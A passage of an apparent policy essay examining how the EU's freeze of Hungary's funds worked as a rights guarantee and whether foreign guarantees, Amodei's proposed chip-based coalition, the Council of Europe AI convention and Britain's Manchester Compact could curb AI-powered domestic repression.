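| December 2022 | Member states suspend 55% of commitments in three regional-aid programmes | About €6.3 billion |
| November 2023 | The European Commission approves an advance under energy rules | €920 million |
| December 2023 | The Commission accepts Hungary's court reforms and unlocks other funds | About €10.2 billion |
| May 2026 | The Commission and Hungary's new government agree terms | €16.4 billion |
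| October 2026 | Member states lift the 2022 suspension | €4.2 billion |
| November 2026 | The Commission finds all but one condition met for recovery funds | Nearly all of €10 billion |

These sums overlap, so they cannot be added together. The 2022 and October 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), and the figure for the advance comes from Euronews (2023). The difference between the 2022 and 2026 figures is mostly money that Hungary permanently lost, because regional aid expires if a country does not spend it in time.

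The payment of December 2023 shows how a guarantor can trade away its guarantee. The Commission unlocked the money a day before Orbán left the room at a summit and let the other leaders open membership talks with Ukraine. Members of the European Parliament suspected a deal to make him drop his veto (Euronews, 2026), and Parliament sued. In February 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court agreed that the decision was unlawful, because the Commission had released the money before the required reforms were in force, but did not find enough evidence that the Commission had misused its powers. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026).

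Orbán passed some court reforms in 2023, but he stayed in power for more than three years after the EU froze Hungary's funds. Péter Magyar defeated him in April 2026 after campaigning on a promise to recover the money (Zsiros, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*, 2026). Parliament then amended more than 100 laws over the summer to meet an August deadline. By September, Hungary had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, widened the courts' power to review prosecutors' decisions and given its anti-corruption authority better access to data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026). The penalty for the one missing condition would probably be "minimal", according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

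The €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds was worth about 8% of Hungary's annual output, or €1,700 per person. The opposition could make a popular promise to recover the money, and the new government then had a reason to reform quickly. But Hungarians were also angry about a weak economy and corruption scandals, so the frozen funds may not have decided the election. The EU's pressure also depended on voters still being able to remove a government. If Orbán had been able to ignore the result, he might have gone without the money indefinitely.

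### Whether guarantees would survive AI

A foreign guarantor does not rely on the leverage of the citizens it protects, but automation could weaken the guarantor at the same time as it weakens those citizens. Much of the pressure to punish Orbán came from politicians who answered to European voters. If European governments stopped needing their own citizens, they might lose interest in anyone else's rights. They could also protect other rulers instead of those rulers' citizens. In March 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand soldiers and police to Bahrain to support its monarchy against a mass uprising.

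A guarantor with its own strategic reasons to act might be more dependable. The United States could oppose AI-powered repression in a neighbouring country because it feared the regime's army, even if it didn't care about the people there. But if fear were its only motive, it would have little reason to object to a friendly dictator.

Military gaps could also widen. In June 2026, Amodei compared a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. A guarantor with the lead could punish a ruler more easily than today, and drones would spare it the casualties that turn voters against foreign interventions. If the ruler had the lead, no guarantor could enforce its guarantee militarily.

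Even a guarantor with the power to help might use that power for its own ends. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, and the treaty let each of them act alone to restore it as a last resort. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Its troops still occupy more than a third of the island. Requiring several guarantors to agree before acting would reduce this danger, but it would also let one of them shield an offender, as the EU's unanimity rule does.

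Breaches might also become harder to detect. Inspectors can count tanks in satellite images, but they would need access to a government's computers to learn that it had ordered its AI to list likely protesters. A settlement that relied on foreign guarantors would have to give them that access before citizens lost the power to insist on it.

### What two AI agreements would bind

Governments already have one treaty on AI and human rights, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but they need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Georgia was among the first to sign, and within three months its police were violently dispersing pro-European protesters. Amodei's coalition would go further than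 the convention. The agreement that Britain proposed in November 2026 deals mostly with other dangers.

| Agreement | What members would accept | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in public uses of AI, with an exemption for national security | Members review each other's reports |
| Amodei's coalition | No AI-powered repression, and safeguards against it at home | Other members could withhold chips and defence |
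| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses | Nobody yet |

Members of Amodei's coalition would need safeguards similar to those he wants for the United States, including limits on autonomous weapons and a ban on government agencies buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries willing to meet its standards in return for chips, shared defence and faster access to new medicines.

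The EU's experience suggests that such conditions work best before a country joins. Hungary reformed to gain membership in 2004 but backslid afterward, and the EU has no procedure for expelling members. A coalition that supplied chips would keep its leverage longer, because members would keep needing new ones. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the share held by a country that could buy no more chips would fall by about 94% in three years.

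Being cut off from the newest chips would be a severe penalty for a government worried about foreign rivals. It would do much less to help that government's own citizens, because a ruler does not need the newest chips to track unarmed people or run a drone police force. To protect them, the cut-off would have to begin before the ruler had enough machines for domestic repression, when the evidence of bad intentions would also be weakest.

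Amodei does not explain who would decide whether a member had broken the rules, or by what majority. Since members would keep full authority over their own affairs, they might have no right to inspect each other's police systems. They would also need each other against common enemies, which would give them a reason to overlook abuses. NATO's founding treaty commits its members to democracy, yet Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece remained a member after its army seized power in 1967.

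The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree the Manchester Compact through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The main worry is that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

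Human control of AI is a different aim from public control of government. A dictator whose police drones obeyed every order would satisfy the first guardrail. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but none of the four guardrails would require a government to hold elections or forbid it to use AI against its opponents. Stronger wording would be hard to agree on, because the G20 works by consensus and its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept foreign supervision of its police.

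Waiting for an international agreement can also delay protections at home. Britain plans to seek such an agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If citizens' leverage halves every three years, they lose about a fifth of what remains during each year of negotiation. In the meantime, Parliament could restrict domestic police robots without other countries' consent.

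The compact could still provide some of what a later guarantor would need. Independent experts who examine frontier models for dangerous behaviour could also learn to check whether a government's systems would refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The AI Security Institute has offered its expertise to other countries and is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A small group of democracies could add a rule on domestic repression to those standards and give each other's inspectors access, without waiting for the rest of the G20.
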